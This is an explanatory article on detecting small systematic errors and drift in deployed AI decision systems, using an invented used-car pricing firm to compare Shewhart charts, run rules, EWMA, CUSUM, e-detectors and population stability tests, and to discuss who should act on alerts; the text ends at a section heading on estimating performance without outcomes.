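# Drift monitoring for deployed AI decision systems: who should see it and how to act on small systematic errors

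## What is drift, and why does a small steady error matter?

Drift monitoring means checking whether a deployed AI system still behaves as it should. Banks, hospitals and retailers use such systems to approve loans, rank patients and set prices, often thousands of times a week. Engineers have long watched deployed software for crashes and slow responses, but an AI system can keep returning answers in the right format while the answers get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such cases silent failures. A small error that leans the same way in every decision is a silent failure that is particularly hard to notice, because each decision looks fine on its own.

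A model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past data. A decision system is a model together with the data, software, rules and people that turn its output into a decision. Naveed and colleagues include much the same parts in their definition. This broad definition is useful because an error can enter through any part. For example, a good pricing model will produce bad prices if a supplier starts sending mileages in kilometres instead of miles.

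The running example is an invented firm that buys 50 used cars a week at about $20,000 each and resells each car eight weeks later. (Zillow, the US property company, once ran a similar business with houses.) A model calculates a price from a car's age, make, mileage and condition, software turns that price into an offer, and a staff buyer can overrule an offer that looks absurd. The firm learns from the resale what it should have paid. The error on a car is the price paid minus the price it should have paid, so the error is positive when the firm overpaid and negative when it underpaid.

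### Systematic error and noise

Here are the errors on five cars, first with a model that has not drifted and then with one that has begun to overpay by 1%, or $200 a car.

| Car | Healthy model | Model that overpays by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A | +$1,500 | +$1,700 |
| B | −$900 | −$700 |
| C | +$400 | +$600 |
| D | −$1,700 | −$1,500 |
| E | +$700 | +$900 |
| Average | $0 | +$200 |

The healthy model is wrong about every car, sometimes by a lot, but its errors cost the firm nothing on average. The scatter of individual errors around their average is called noise. It comes from factors missing from the model's data, such as a smell of smoke in the upholstery or who turns up at the resale auction. The $200 is systematic error, which goes in the same direction across many decisions and so does not average out.

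The distinction between systematic and random error is older than AI. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement. Random error is the unpredictable remainder, and JCGM notes that people generally assume it averages to zero. Once the firm knows about the $200 error, it can subtract $200 from every offer, but no fixed correction will remove the random error.

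Many teams track the average size of their errors, ignoring the plus or minus signs. A team that watches only this figure can miss a lean almost completely. On the five cars above, the figure moves from $1,040 to $1,080, a change unlikely to draw attention.

### Why single cars do not give it away

Suppose the firm's errors have a standard deviation of 8%, or $1,600 on a $20,000 car. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about two cars in three are priced within $1,600 of the right price. Now the model begins to price cars 1% too high on average. The number of cars the firm overpays for rises from about 25 to 27 or 28 of the 50 it buys each week. A manager might review the worst deals every Friday, the ones where the firm paid at least 10% too much, and find six or seven instead of the usual five or so. Each has a plausible explanation, such as a missed dent or a slow auction, and all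 the explanations may be true.

A steady error is hard to detect even in weekly totals. The error costs $10,000 a week, but if the errors on different cars are independent, noise alone typically moves the weekly total up or down by about $11,300 ($1,600 times the square root of 50). A model with no steady error will therefore overpay by $10,000 or more in nearly one week out of five.

The lean becomes easier to distinguish from the noise as the number of cars grows. Noise partly cancels, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of cars, while the lean grows in direct proportion. Over a year and 2,600 cars, the noise comes to roughly $82,000 in either direction and the lean to $520,000. If the firm plans on a profit of $1,000 a car, the lean reduces that profit by a fifth, and the loss can't be traced to any particular car. Control charts, which plot a measure over time against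 limits, can show the lean well before the end of the year.

The firm loses its own money and will eventually notice the loss in its accounts. When the cost falls on outsiders, such as loan applicants who each get a slightly worse rate, the error may never be found. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on earlier work on incident reporting to explain that a harm can spread over thousands of people and yet be unobservable in any one of them. Because each person has little to complain about, complaints are a poor way to detect such an error.

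Averaging over more cars can hide errors that cancel each other out. Suppose 30 of the 50 weekly cars run on petrol and 20 are electric. The model underpays by 2% on the petrol cars, or $400 each, and overpays by 3% on the electric ones, or $600 each. Both errors total $12,000, so the overall average error is zero even though the model is wrong about both segments. Checks on separate segments, or slices, are meant to catch this, but Naveed and colleagues found them in fewer sources than simple threshold checks.

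The two errors will not keep cancelling out, because owners of petrol cars get low offers and sell elsewhere, while owners of electric cars get high offers and accept them. If the weekly mix moves to 20 petrol and 30 electric, the firm saves $8,000 on the petrol cars and overpays $18,000 on the electric ones. It is now losing $10,000 a week, an average of $200 a car, although nobody has changed the model.

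### Where the lean comes from

That last step is an example of drift, which is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and true outcomes. Writers usually describe drift in terms of probabilities. If *x* stands for the inputs (age, mileage, fuel) and *y* for the true outcome (the resale value), then P(*x*) describes how often each kind of car appears, and P(*y*|*x*) describes what a given kind of car is worth.

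Covariate drift, or virtual drift, is a change in P(*x*) without a change in P(*y*|*x*). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customers' demographics shift over the years. Such a change may do no harm, because a model that prices every sort of car correctly will still do so when the mix is different. It does harm when the new inputs are of a kind the model already handled poorly, as with the electric cars.

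It can be hard to tell which has happened, as a hospital case shows. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives the changed mix of patients as a possible cause. It also notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in that first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may well have been right.

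When P(*y*|*x*) changes, the same inputs lead to a different outcome, and what the model learned is out of date. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey of ways to keep models current, gives the example of consumers whose behaviour changed with the pandemic. For the car firm, the cause might be a city announcing a charge on older diesels. A five-year-old diesel with 60,000 miles has the same inputs as it did last month but now sells for less, and a check on the inputs alone would not show this. This kind of drift arguably matters most to a firm that depends on resale prices, yet only two of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues monitor it, while changes in the inputs are among the things most often monitored. This is probably because a direct check needs true outcomes, which arrive late. The delay also explains the interest in proxy signals, which are early quantities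 that stand in for the true outcomes.

Predictions can also get worse when the world has not changed but the system has developed a fault. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong formats, missing values and bugs in the software around the model among the causes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found in a consent order that a coding error had led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders inaccurate credit scores (*Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025). The order attributes the error to "test code" that Equifax had introduced into a live scoring server. *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors*, in National Mortgage News, reports that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of them saw a drop of 25 points or more. Those counts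 cover only the scores that were too low, so they do not show whether the errors leaned downwards on balance, but they do show that a working system can produce many wrong scores that look plausible.

"Concept drift" often means only a change in P(*y*|*x*), but *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves it for changes that no one could foresee, which excludes the usual temperature changes between summer and winter. The car firm also sees seasonal changes, since convertibles sell for more every spring. Whether this rise looks like drift depends on the baseline, the period or data set against which the firm compares current behaviour. It may look like drift every year if the firm compares April with January to March, but not if it compares April with the previous April.

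*Learning from Data Streams* remarks that dictionaries mostly treat drift as slow. The word has a similar meaning in measurement, where JCGM uses *instrumental drift* for a gradual change in an instrument's readings while the thing it measures stays the same. In AI systems, by contrast, the world often changes while the model stays fixed. The change can also be sudden, as a software fault usually is.

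A model can also be wrong in one direction from its first day. If the firm's developers had fitted the model to dealers' asking prices, and cars generally sell for a little less, every offer would be slightly high. This is systematic error without drift. The firm could find it only by comparing the model's output with true outcomes, because a comparison with the launch period would show no change.

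The sepsis model seems to have had a related built-in flaw. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it was limited to data from before clinicians began to suspect sepsis, and in 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. It had learned to pick up the clinicians' suspicion. The parallel with the car firm is loose because the model erred in both directions, missing patients and raising many false alarms.

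### Who might look, and what has to follow

Four groups in the car firm might have reason to look at a dashboard of the model's errors. The operating team, made up of the buyers and the staff who prepare and sell the cars, works with the system's decisions every day and deals with their consequences. The model team builds, maintains and changes the model. Independent reviewers work in risk, audit or compliance, and neither built the system nor run it. The sponsor is the executive who commissioned the system, pays for it and answers for its results. The operating team is closest to the cars, but this helps less when no single car shows evidence of the error.

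In practice, there is no agreed division of labour for monitoring. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with over 250 participants, and Rao and colleagues list "Who should do monitoring?" among the questions still open at the end. Another participant asked who could act on a finding, if there was one. These are notes of participants' comments, not survey results, but they fit the view of Naveed and colleagues that monitoring depends as much on assigned responsibilities and routes for escalating problems as on the detector's accuracy.

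Correcting an error takes several steps. The firm records the signed error on each car as it sells and compares the average with the baseline. If the average moves past a limit set beforehand, an alert goes to a named person. The firm then investigates whether the bias is real, which cars it affects, and whether the market, the data or the code is causing it. Someone with the authority to act decides whether to adjust the offers, stop buying some kinds of car, or wait for more evidence. Finally, the firm makes the correction and checks that it worked.

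Naveed and colleagues found broad, largely automated support for observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, but setting up the monitors, investigating findings and responding to them still depend heavily on people. So a prompt, correct alert can have no effect if it reaches a data scientist who has no authority to change prices or a manager who doesn't understand the chart.

The car firm overpays by $10,000 for each week the error goes uncorrected. Because cars take time to resell, the firm has bought about 400 overpriced cars and overpaid by $80,000 in total by the time the first one sells, and a correction changes only future offers.

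## How can an error of one per cent be detected?

This section assumes for now that the car firm learns the right price of each car on the day of purchase, although it actually has to wait for the resale. The firm then has 50 signed errors each week and wants to know whether their average is further from zero than noise alone would explain.

### The noise in a weekly average

The errors on single cars have a standard deviation of 8%, and an average of 50 errors varies much less. Statisticians call the standard deviation of an average its standard error. If the errors are independent, it is

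standard error = 8% ÷ √50 = 1.13%

A systematic error of 1% moves the weekly average by 0.88 standard errors (1 ÷ 1.13), too little to stand out in a single week. Each method below either combines evidence from several weeks or detects the error only when one week is unusually bad.

### Shewhart's control chart

Control charts originated in manufacturing. Around 1920 the Western Electric Company, which made telephone equipment, noticed that repeatedly adjusting a process to compensate for its latest deviation could make the output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). The car firm would have the same problem if it corrected its offers every Monday by the previous week's average error. Each correction would add the previous week's noise to the current week's, raising the standard deviation of the weekly average from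 1.13% to 1.6%.

Western Electric gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, a physicist, who devised the control chart in 1924. The user plots each new average in time order, with a centre line at the expected value and a limit three standard errors away on either side. The user looks for a cause if a point falls outside the limits and otherwise leaves the process alone. The car firm's limits are +3.4% and −3.4%.

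The usual measure of such a chart is its average run length, the average time until it raises an alarm. If each week has the same probability *p* of an alarm, independently of the other weeks, the average run length is 1/*p* weeks. A healthy model produces a weekly average outside the limits with a probability of 0.0027, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 weeks. When the model overpays by 1%, the upper limit is only 2.12 standard errors above the new average. The probability of an alarm rises to 0.0172 a week, and the average wait is 58 weeks, by which time the firm has overpaid by $580,000. The wait varies widely and would exceed 100 weeks in more than one case out of six.

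If the firm narrowed the limits to two standard errors, it would detect the bias in seven or eight weeks on average, but it would also get a false alarm about every 22 weeks. Shewhart chose three because, in his experience of many industrial processes, it roughly balanced the cost of needless searches against the cost of missing real problems. A firm whose costs differ might reasonably choose another limit.

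The chart works very well for large differences. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, compared the strength of an alloy from five suppliers, with five tests on each. Three of the five averages fell outside the limits. The lowest was more than seven standard errors below the centre, whereas the car firm is looking for a shift of less than one standard error.

### Several points in a row

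A systematic error also tends to produce longer runs of points on one side of zero. If a model has no systematic error, its weekly average is as likely to be above zero as below it, while a model that overpays by 1% produces a positive average in about 81% of weeks. In 1941 Shewhart recommended treating seven or more consecutive points on the same side of the centre line as a warning that the average may have moved.

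With a healthy model, a run of seven weeks on the same side turns up once every 127 weeks on average (2⁷ − 1), as it would with a fair coin. With the 1% lean, the average wait is about 18 weeks. This is much shorter than the 58 weeks, but the firm gets almost three times as many false alarms. A later version of the rule, which Lloyd Nelson published in 1984, requires nine in a row. It gives a false alarm every 511 weeks on average and takes about 29 weeks to detect the lean.

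A run rule uses only the sign of each average. One slightly negative week breaks the run, even if the weeks on either side were strongly positive. The next two charts also use the size of each deviation.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, is a running average in which older weeks count for less. If *z* is this week's average error in standard errors, the new value of the chart is

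EWMA this week = *λ* × *z* + (1 − *λ*) × EWMA last week

With a small *λ*, past weeks affect the smoothed value for longer. At *λ* = 0.133, a week's weight halves about every five weeks. The chart raises an alarm when the smoothed value passes a limit. This limit can be much closer to zero than Shewhart's because the smoothed value is much less noisy. At a setting that gives one false alarm in 465 weeks, the limit for the car firm is 0.86%.

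E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in the journal *Biometrika* in 1954. It has two running totals, one for overpaying and one for underpaying:

upper sum = max(0, last week's upper sum + *z* − *k*)

lower sum = max(0, last week's lower sum − *z* − *k*)

Subtracting the allowance *k* every week keeps a healthy model's sums falling back to zero. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold *h*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that users generally set *k* to half the shift they want to find quickly. An allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 therefore suit a shift of one standard error, which is close to the firm's 0.88.

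One standard error is about $11,300 of overpayment a week. Each week the firm adds its total overpayment to a running balance, subtracts $5,660, and resets the balance to zero if it is negative. It investigates when the balance passes $56,600. A systematic overpayment of 1% costs $10,000 a week, so the balance grows by about $4,340 a week and reaches the threshold in about 13 weeks.

The following invented figures show one such case. The model is healthy for two weeks and begins to overpay in week 3.

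| Week | Average error | In standard errors (*z*) | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.3% | +0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.6% | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | +0.2% | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | +2.1% | +1.9 | 2.0 |
| 6 | −0.6% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | +1.2% | +1.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | +2.4% | +2.1 | 3.2 |
| 9 | +0.5% | +0.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | −0.1% | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| 11 | +1.8% | +1.6 | 3.6 |
| 12 | +0.9% | +0.8 | 3.9 |
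| 13 | +1.9% | +1.7 | 5.1 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 13. No single week came near Shewhart's limit of 3.4%, and the negative averages in weeks 6 and 10 prevented a run of seven. The sum was last at zero in week 2, so the trouble started at roughly that time. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for the size of the shift, which adds the allowance to the final sum divided by the number of weeks since the sum was last zero. Here the result is 0.5 + 5.1/11 = 0.96 standard errors, or 1.1%.

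Published tables also imply thirteen weeks. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) calculated that this CUSUM takes an average of 17.0 periods to find a shift of 0.75 standard errors and 10.4 to find a shift of 1.00. The firm's shift of 0.88 lies between these two sizes. An EWMA with the same rate of false alarms took 16.0 and 10.1 periods, and they concluded that the two methods differed little in practice.

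| Method | Weeks to a false alarm, healthy model | Weeks to an alarm, 1% lean | Overpaid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, three standard errors | 370 | 58 | $580,000 |
| Seven in a row | 127 | 18 | $180,000 |
| Nine in a row | 511 | 29 | $290,000 |
| EWMA, *λ* = 0.133 | 465 | 12 | $120,000 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | 465 | 13 | $130,000 |

All the figures are averages for methods that watch for errors in both directions. The CUSUM finds the lean more than four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms, so there is little reason to rely on a Shewhart chart alone for this purpose. The Shewhart chart is faster for large faults. It detects a sudden shift of three standard errors, or 3.4%, in 2.0 weeks, compared with 2.6 weeks for the CUSUM. Many users therefore run both. Lucas and Saccucci suggest widening the Shewhart limits in that case, to between 4.0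 and 4.5 standard errors, to avoid adding many false alarms.

No chart detects every systematic error in a useful time. If the model overpaid by only 0.28%, or $57 a car, the CUSUM would take 139 weeks on average to detect it. The firm would have to buy more cars, reduce the noise, or accept that it can't detect an error of that size.

After a repair, the firm can restart the CUSUM with both sums at half the threshold instead of zero. A shift of one standard error that the repair failed to remove then takes 6.4 weeks to detect instead of 10.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 weeks to 430.

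These methods are established. *Control charts* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out procedures for CUSUM charts, which can track yes-or-no results as well as measurements. A lender could use one to monitor loan defaults.

### When the weekly noise is larger than it looks

The standard error of 1.13% assumes that the errors are independent, but cars sold in the same week share a market. Bad weather or a jump in interest rates can push all 50 resale prices the same way. Lucas and Saccucci describe the same problem in chemical plants, where taking more samples in a period reduces the variation within that period but not between periods.

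Suppose the shared variation has a standard deviation of 1%. The weekly average then has a standard deviation of √(1.13² + 1²), or 1.51%. If the firm leaves its Shewhart limits at 3.4%, it will get a false alarm about every 41 weeks instead of every 370. If it recalculates the limits correctly, the CUSUM takes about 22 weeks to find a 1% lean. Even buying 1,000 cars a week would not bring the standard deviation of the average below 1%. The firm should therefore estimate the noise from the actual scatter of its weekly averages, not only from the scatter of single cars.

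### How many cars does a single test need?

A common alternative to a chart is to collect data on a fixed number of cars and test once whether their average error differs from zero. The test's level is the probability of reporting a lean when there is none, and its power is the probability of detecting a lean when there is one. Common choices are a level of 5% and a power of 80%.

At the 5% level, the test reports a lean when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of the possible averages to pass that line, the true lean has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. A lean of 1% must therefore equal 2.80 × 8%/√*n*, which gives

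*n* = (2.80 × 8% ÷ 1%)² ≈ 500 cars

That is ten weeks of buying. To find a lean half as large, the firm would need four times as many cars, about 2,000.

The test takes ten weeks, compared with 13 for the CUSUM, only if someone chooses the ten weeks in advance and the lean is present throughout. A firm doesn't know when a lean will begin, so it is tempted to run the test every week. If it tests each week's new cars separately at the 5% level, it should expect between two and three false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one.

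Retesting all the cars so far every week is less bad, because successive tests share most of their data. But while each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is still about a third after 50 weekly tests. It keeps rising towards certainty as testing continues, because a random total will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of its standard error.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

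In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every new observation. This test and its successors can be understood as a series of bets. The firm starts with an imaginary $1 and bets each week that the model overpays. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the model is healthy, the expected value of the stake after each week equals its value before. Statisticians call the value of such a stake a test martingale.

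For a lean of 0.88 standard errors and errors that follow the bell curve, the firm multiplies the stake each week by

exp(0.88 × *z* − 0.88²/2)

If the model overpays by 1%, an average week multiplies the stake by about 1.48. A week with an average error of exactly zero multiplies it by 0.68. Under Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. So if the model is healthy, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often the firm checks. If the model overpays by 1% from the start, the stake reaches $20 in about nine weeks on average.

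A confidence sequence does the same for an estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look, whereas a confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true lean, so the firm can look every day and stop when it likes. The intervals have to be wider to allow this. After 12 weeks and 600 cars, the ordinary interval is the average plus or minus 0.64%, while a common kind of confidence sequence gives roughly plus or minus 1%.

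The stake responds slowly to a lean that starts late. During 20 healthy weeks it typically shrinks to about 1/2,500 of a dollar, and if the model then begins to overpay, the stake takes about another 20 weeks just to recover. The CUSUM avoids this by never going below zero. The two calculations are otherwise almost the same, because the logarithm of the stake's weekly multiplier is proportional to *z* minus half the shift. This is why *k* is usually set to half the shift. But because the CUSUM keeps starting afresh, it will eventually raise a false alarm. The firm can therefore limit how often false alarms occur, but not the probability of ever raising one.

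*E-detectors* (2022) sets out a general method. Suppose the firm adds $1 to a pot every week and bets the whole pot each time. If the model is healthy, the pot's expected value can't exceed the amount the firm has put in. So if the firm raises an alarm when the pot reaches $1,000, it will have put in at least $1,000 on average by the time of a false alarm, which takes at least 1,000 weeks. An e-detector is any running quantity whose expected value is limited in this way. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a firm that doesn't know how large an error to expect can split its bets among errors of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

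The main advantage of e-detectors over the CUSUM is that their guarantee need not depend on errors following a bell curve. The run lengths in the table above assume a bell curve, but extreme errors in car prices may be more common than that curve predicts. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the field, describes e-detectors as, to its authors' knowledge, the first methods with a provable limit on the average run length for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown.

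A chart can have a long average run length and still raise false alarms in a bad pattern. If a chart raised a false alarm in its first week half the time, and otherwise ran for 929 weeks, its average run length would be 465 weeks, the same as the CUSUM's, but no one would want to use it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes this objection to relying on the average alone, and adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any given time. The concern is mostly theoretical for the standard charts. Lucas and Saccucci found that, except at the very start, an EWMA's false alarms are spread out almost as they would be if the risk were the same every week.

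*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves both kinds of limit for one method, which calculates the pot against every distribution that would count as healthy and uses the smallest result. With an alarm threshold of *A*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *A* weeks, and the probability of one within *m* weeks is at most *m*/*A*. A threshold of 1,040 therefore limits the risk over a 52-week year to at most 5%. If errors follow the bell curve, a dollar staked when the 1% lean begins would typically take about 18 weeks to grow to $1,040. This is somewhat longer than the wait with the CUSUM, but the limit on false alarms is stricter.

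### The cost of watching many segments

An overall chart misses errors that cancel out, such as those on the petrol and electric cars. A separate CUSUM for the 20 electric cars a week would detect their 3% error in about five weeks. But smaller segments are noisier: with ten cars a week, the standard error is 2.5%, and the same CUSUM would need about 60 weeks to detect a 1% error.

More segments also mean more false alarms. Suppose a much larger firm watches 200 segments, each with 50 cars a week, and all of them are healthy. With the CUSUM above, the firm should expect 0.43 false alarms a week (200/465), or about 22 a year. Shewhart charts would give about 28 a year. A weekly test at the 5% level would give an average of ten a week, and staff would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

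The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. By a standard approximation, raising *h* from 5 to about 8.1 lengthens the average time to a false alarm from 465 weeks to about 10,400, so the 200 charts together produce about one false alarm a year. The average time to detect a real 1% lean in one segment grows from 13 weeks to about 21. This seems worthwhile, because detection takes less than twice as long and false alarms become more than 20 times rarer.

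If the firm wants to limit the probability of any false alarm, it can add up the limits for the segments. With the method in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, the probability for one segment over a year is at most 52/*A*, so the total for 200 segments is at most 200 × 52/*A*. A threshold of 208,000 lowers this limit to 5%. Because the stake grows by a constant factor in a typical week, multiplying the threshold by 200 adds only about 14 weeks to the wait, for a total of about 31 weeks. This limit is valid even if the segments are related, as they will be when they share a market. But it is cautious, so a firm that can tolerate a few needless investigations a year would do better with the lower threshold.

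The choice of segments matters as much as the threshold. Each unnecessary segment either produces more false alarms or delays finding errors in the others. It makes sense to start with the few segments where an error would be expensive or unfair, and to keep the overall chart alongside them.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Every chart needs a baseline. When the firm knows the true prices, the centre line can be zero, but the firm still has to estimate the size of the noise from a reference period. Other measures, such as the average offer, have no correct value, so their centre line has to come from past data too.

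A short baseline is noisy. If the firm sets the centre line to its average error over the first ten weeks, the centre line has a standard error of 0.36%, about a third of the 1% systematic error the firm hopes to detect. If the centre line is wrong by 0.36%, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every 94 weeks instead of every 465. With a year of data, the standard error falls to 0.16%, and a centre line wrong by that amount leads to a false alarm about every 280 weeks.

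The estimate of the noise has the same problem. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* points out that a standard deviation estimated from a limited sample is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. It recommends widening the limits so that the average time to a false alarm reaches its target with 90% probability. In its example of an EWMA with 100 baseline measurements, the multiplier for the limits rises from 2.94 to 3.38.

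A baseline can also contain the fault the firm is looking for. Shewhart found this in 204 measurements of electrical insulation that had changed during the test. The standard deviation of the whole set was 465, but he estimated 328 from the variation within groups of four consecutive measurements. Limits based on the first figure would have been over 40% too wide, making the changes harder to detect. The car firm can do something similar by comparing neighbouring weeks, though this will miss noise that changes slowly.

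A moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 12 weeks, keeps up with the market, but for the same reason it absorbs slow drift. Suppose the model's error grows by 0.02% a week and reaches 1% after 50 weeks. The weeks in the baseline are on average six and a half weeks old, so the current week is never more than 0.13%, or $26 a car, above the baseline. The chart will show almost nothing while the firm's losses grow to $10,000 a week. A sudden 1% error is only slightly easier to detect, because the gap between the current week and the baseline shrinks every week and is gone after 12, about when the CUSUM would be expected to raise its alarm.

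A fixed baseline would show both errors, but it goes out of date. If the market becomes more volatile and the standard deviation of single errors rises from 8% to 10%, the old Shewhart limits will produce a false alarm about every 61 weeks, even with no lean. A chart of average offers would go out of date faster, because car prices rise over the years and this harmless change would eventually keep the chart in permanent alarm.

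Some methods don't need a baseline set in advance. The survey of anytime-valid inference describes one by Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) for cases where the starting level is unknown. It computes one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest. If no single level is consistent with both, the level must have changed somewhere in between. The firm doesn't have to choose a reference period, but it can't use this method to check whether the level was right to begin with.

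A fixed baseline is safer for the car firm. The centre line should be zero wherever true prices are available, and the firm should schedule reviews of the noise estimate, perhaps once a year. It should also check that the recent data are healthy before replacing a baseline. If the firm resets the chart to the latest level after each alarm, the baseline will absorb the drift in steps, as a moving baseline does week by week.

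## What can be watched while the true outcomes are still unknown?

The charts use the error on each car, which the car firm learns only at resale, eight weeks after purchase. This wait between a decision and its true result is called the outcome delay. If the model starts pricing cars 1% too high, the first overpriced cars sell eight weeks later, and the CUSUM then needs about 13 weeks of results, so the alarm comes about 21 weeks after the fault began. By then the firm has overpaid by $210,000 for 1,050 cars, 400 of which are still unsold.

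In medicine the delay can be shorter. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, work with a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which customers will leave. The true outcome is known after 37 days, because the model predicts a week before a subscription expires and the customer then has 30 days to renew.

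Lenders wait much longer for outcomes. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain that default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. If a bank approves 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, it has to wait a year to compare actual defaults with the expected five. A fault can therefore affect a full year of loans before the first complete results arrive.

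The results that arrive first may not be typical. Cars that sell in the first fortnight could be the ones the firm bought most cheaply. Leest and colleagues met a similar problem in a set of resolved loans, where a recent loan appears only if it was resolved early. The car firm can reduce the bias by comparing cars over the same time since purchase, for example this month's purchases that sold within four weeks with last year's that sold within four weeks.

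### Comparing inputs and outputs with the past

Inputs and outputs are available at once, so many teams test whether their distribution has changed. The population stability index (PSI) is, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, close to an industry standard in credit scoring. The user divides a quantity into groups and compares each group's current share, *p*, with its share in the baseline, *q*:

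PSI = sum over all groups of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

By custom, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and a higher value means a large one. Suppose the car firm's purchases change from 60% petrol and 40% electric to the reverse. The index is

(0.4 − 0.6) × ln(0.4/0.6) + (0.6 − 0.4) × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.16

This is the change in mix that earlier turned two offsetting errors into a loss of $10,000 a week. Here the index gives a useful warning eight weeks before the first resale.

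The index gives no useful warning of a 1% shift in offers across all cars. Suppose the firm makes 100 offers a week to buy its 50 cars, and the offers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $6,000. When a bell curve shifts without changing shape, the index is roughly the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. A 1% shift, or $200, gives (200/6,000)², or about 0.001, which is a hundredth of the lower threshold of 0.1. The offers would have to rise by about $1,900, nearly 10%, to reach that threshold.

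A lower threshold would not help, because chance variation also raises the index. With ten groups of equal size and 100 offers a week, the index averages about 0.09 when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 in roughly one week out of three. Even over a full year of 5,200 offers, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.0017, which is more than the lean produces.

The customary thresholds ignore the number of cases. As an alternative, Du Pisanie and colleagues describe simulating many samples from the baseline and setting the limit at a value that the index rarely exceeds by chance. This solves the problem for small samples, but in a large one, such as a bank's million applicants, almost any difference is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore also propose measures of the size of a change, such as the overlap between the old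 and new distributions.

Tests on outputs can miss changes that cancel out. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, drift in one customer attribute lowers the predicted risk while drift in another raises it, and the average prediction stays the same. It is therefore sensible to test the main inputs as well as the output. Input tests are also good at finding crude data faults, such as mileages that are suddenly recorded in kilometres.

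### Large changes that do no harm

The index measures how much the inputs have changed, so the shift from petrol to electric cars gives an index of 0.16 even if the model prices both kinds correctly and the firm loses nothing. Any loss depends on how wrong the model is about the new inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a hospital model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. The patient data changed over time, but the model's performance fell little or not at all. If every change in the data had set off an alarm, the hospital would have investigated a problem that hardly existed.

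The same drift alarm can have several causes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where visits from younger users suddenly fall. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, which then need repair. The drift test gives the same result in all three cases, so the engineer needs other information, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to identify the cause.

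Even a confirmed data fault may have little effect on predictions. In a twelve-week simulation with the streaming data, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues broke the link to customers' profiles for a substantial share of cases. Repairing the link would have improved the predictions very little. A change in how the system recorded payment types harmed them more in the same week.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

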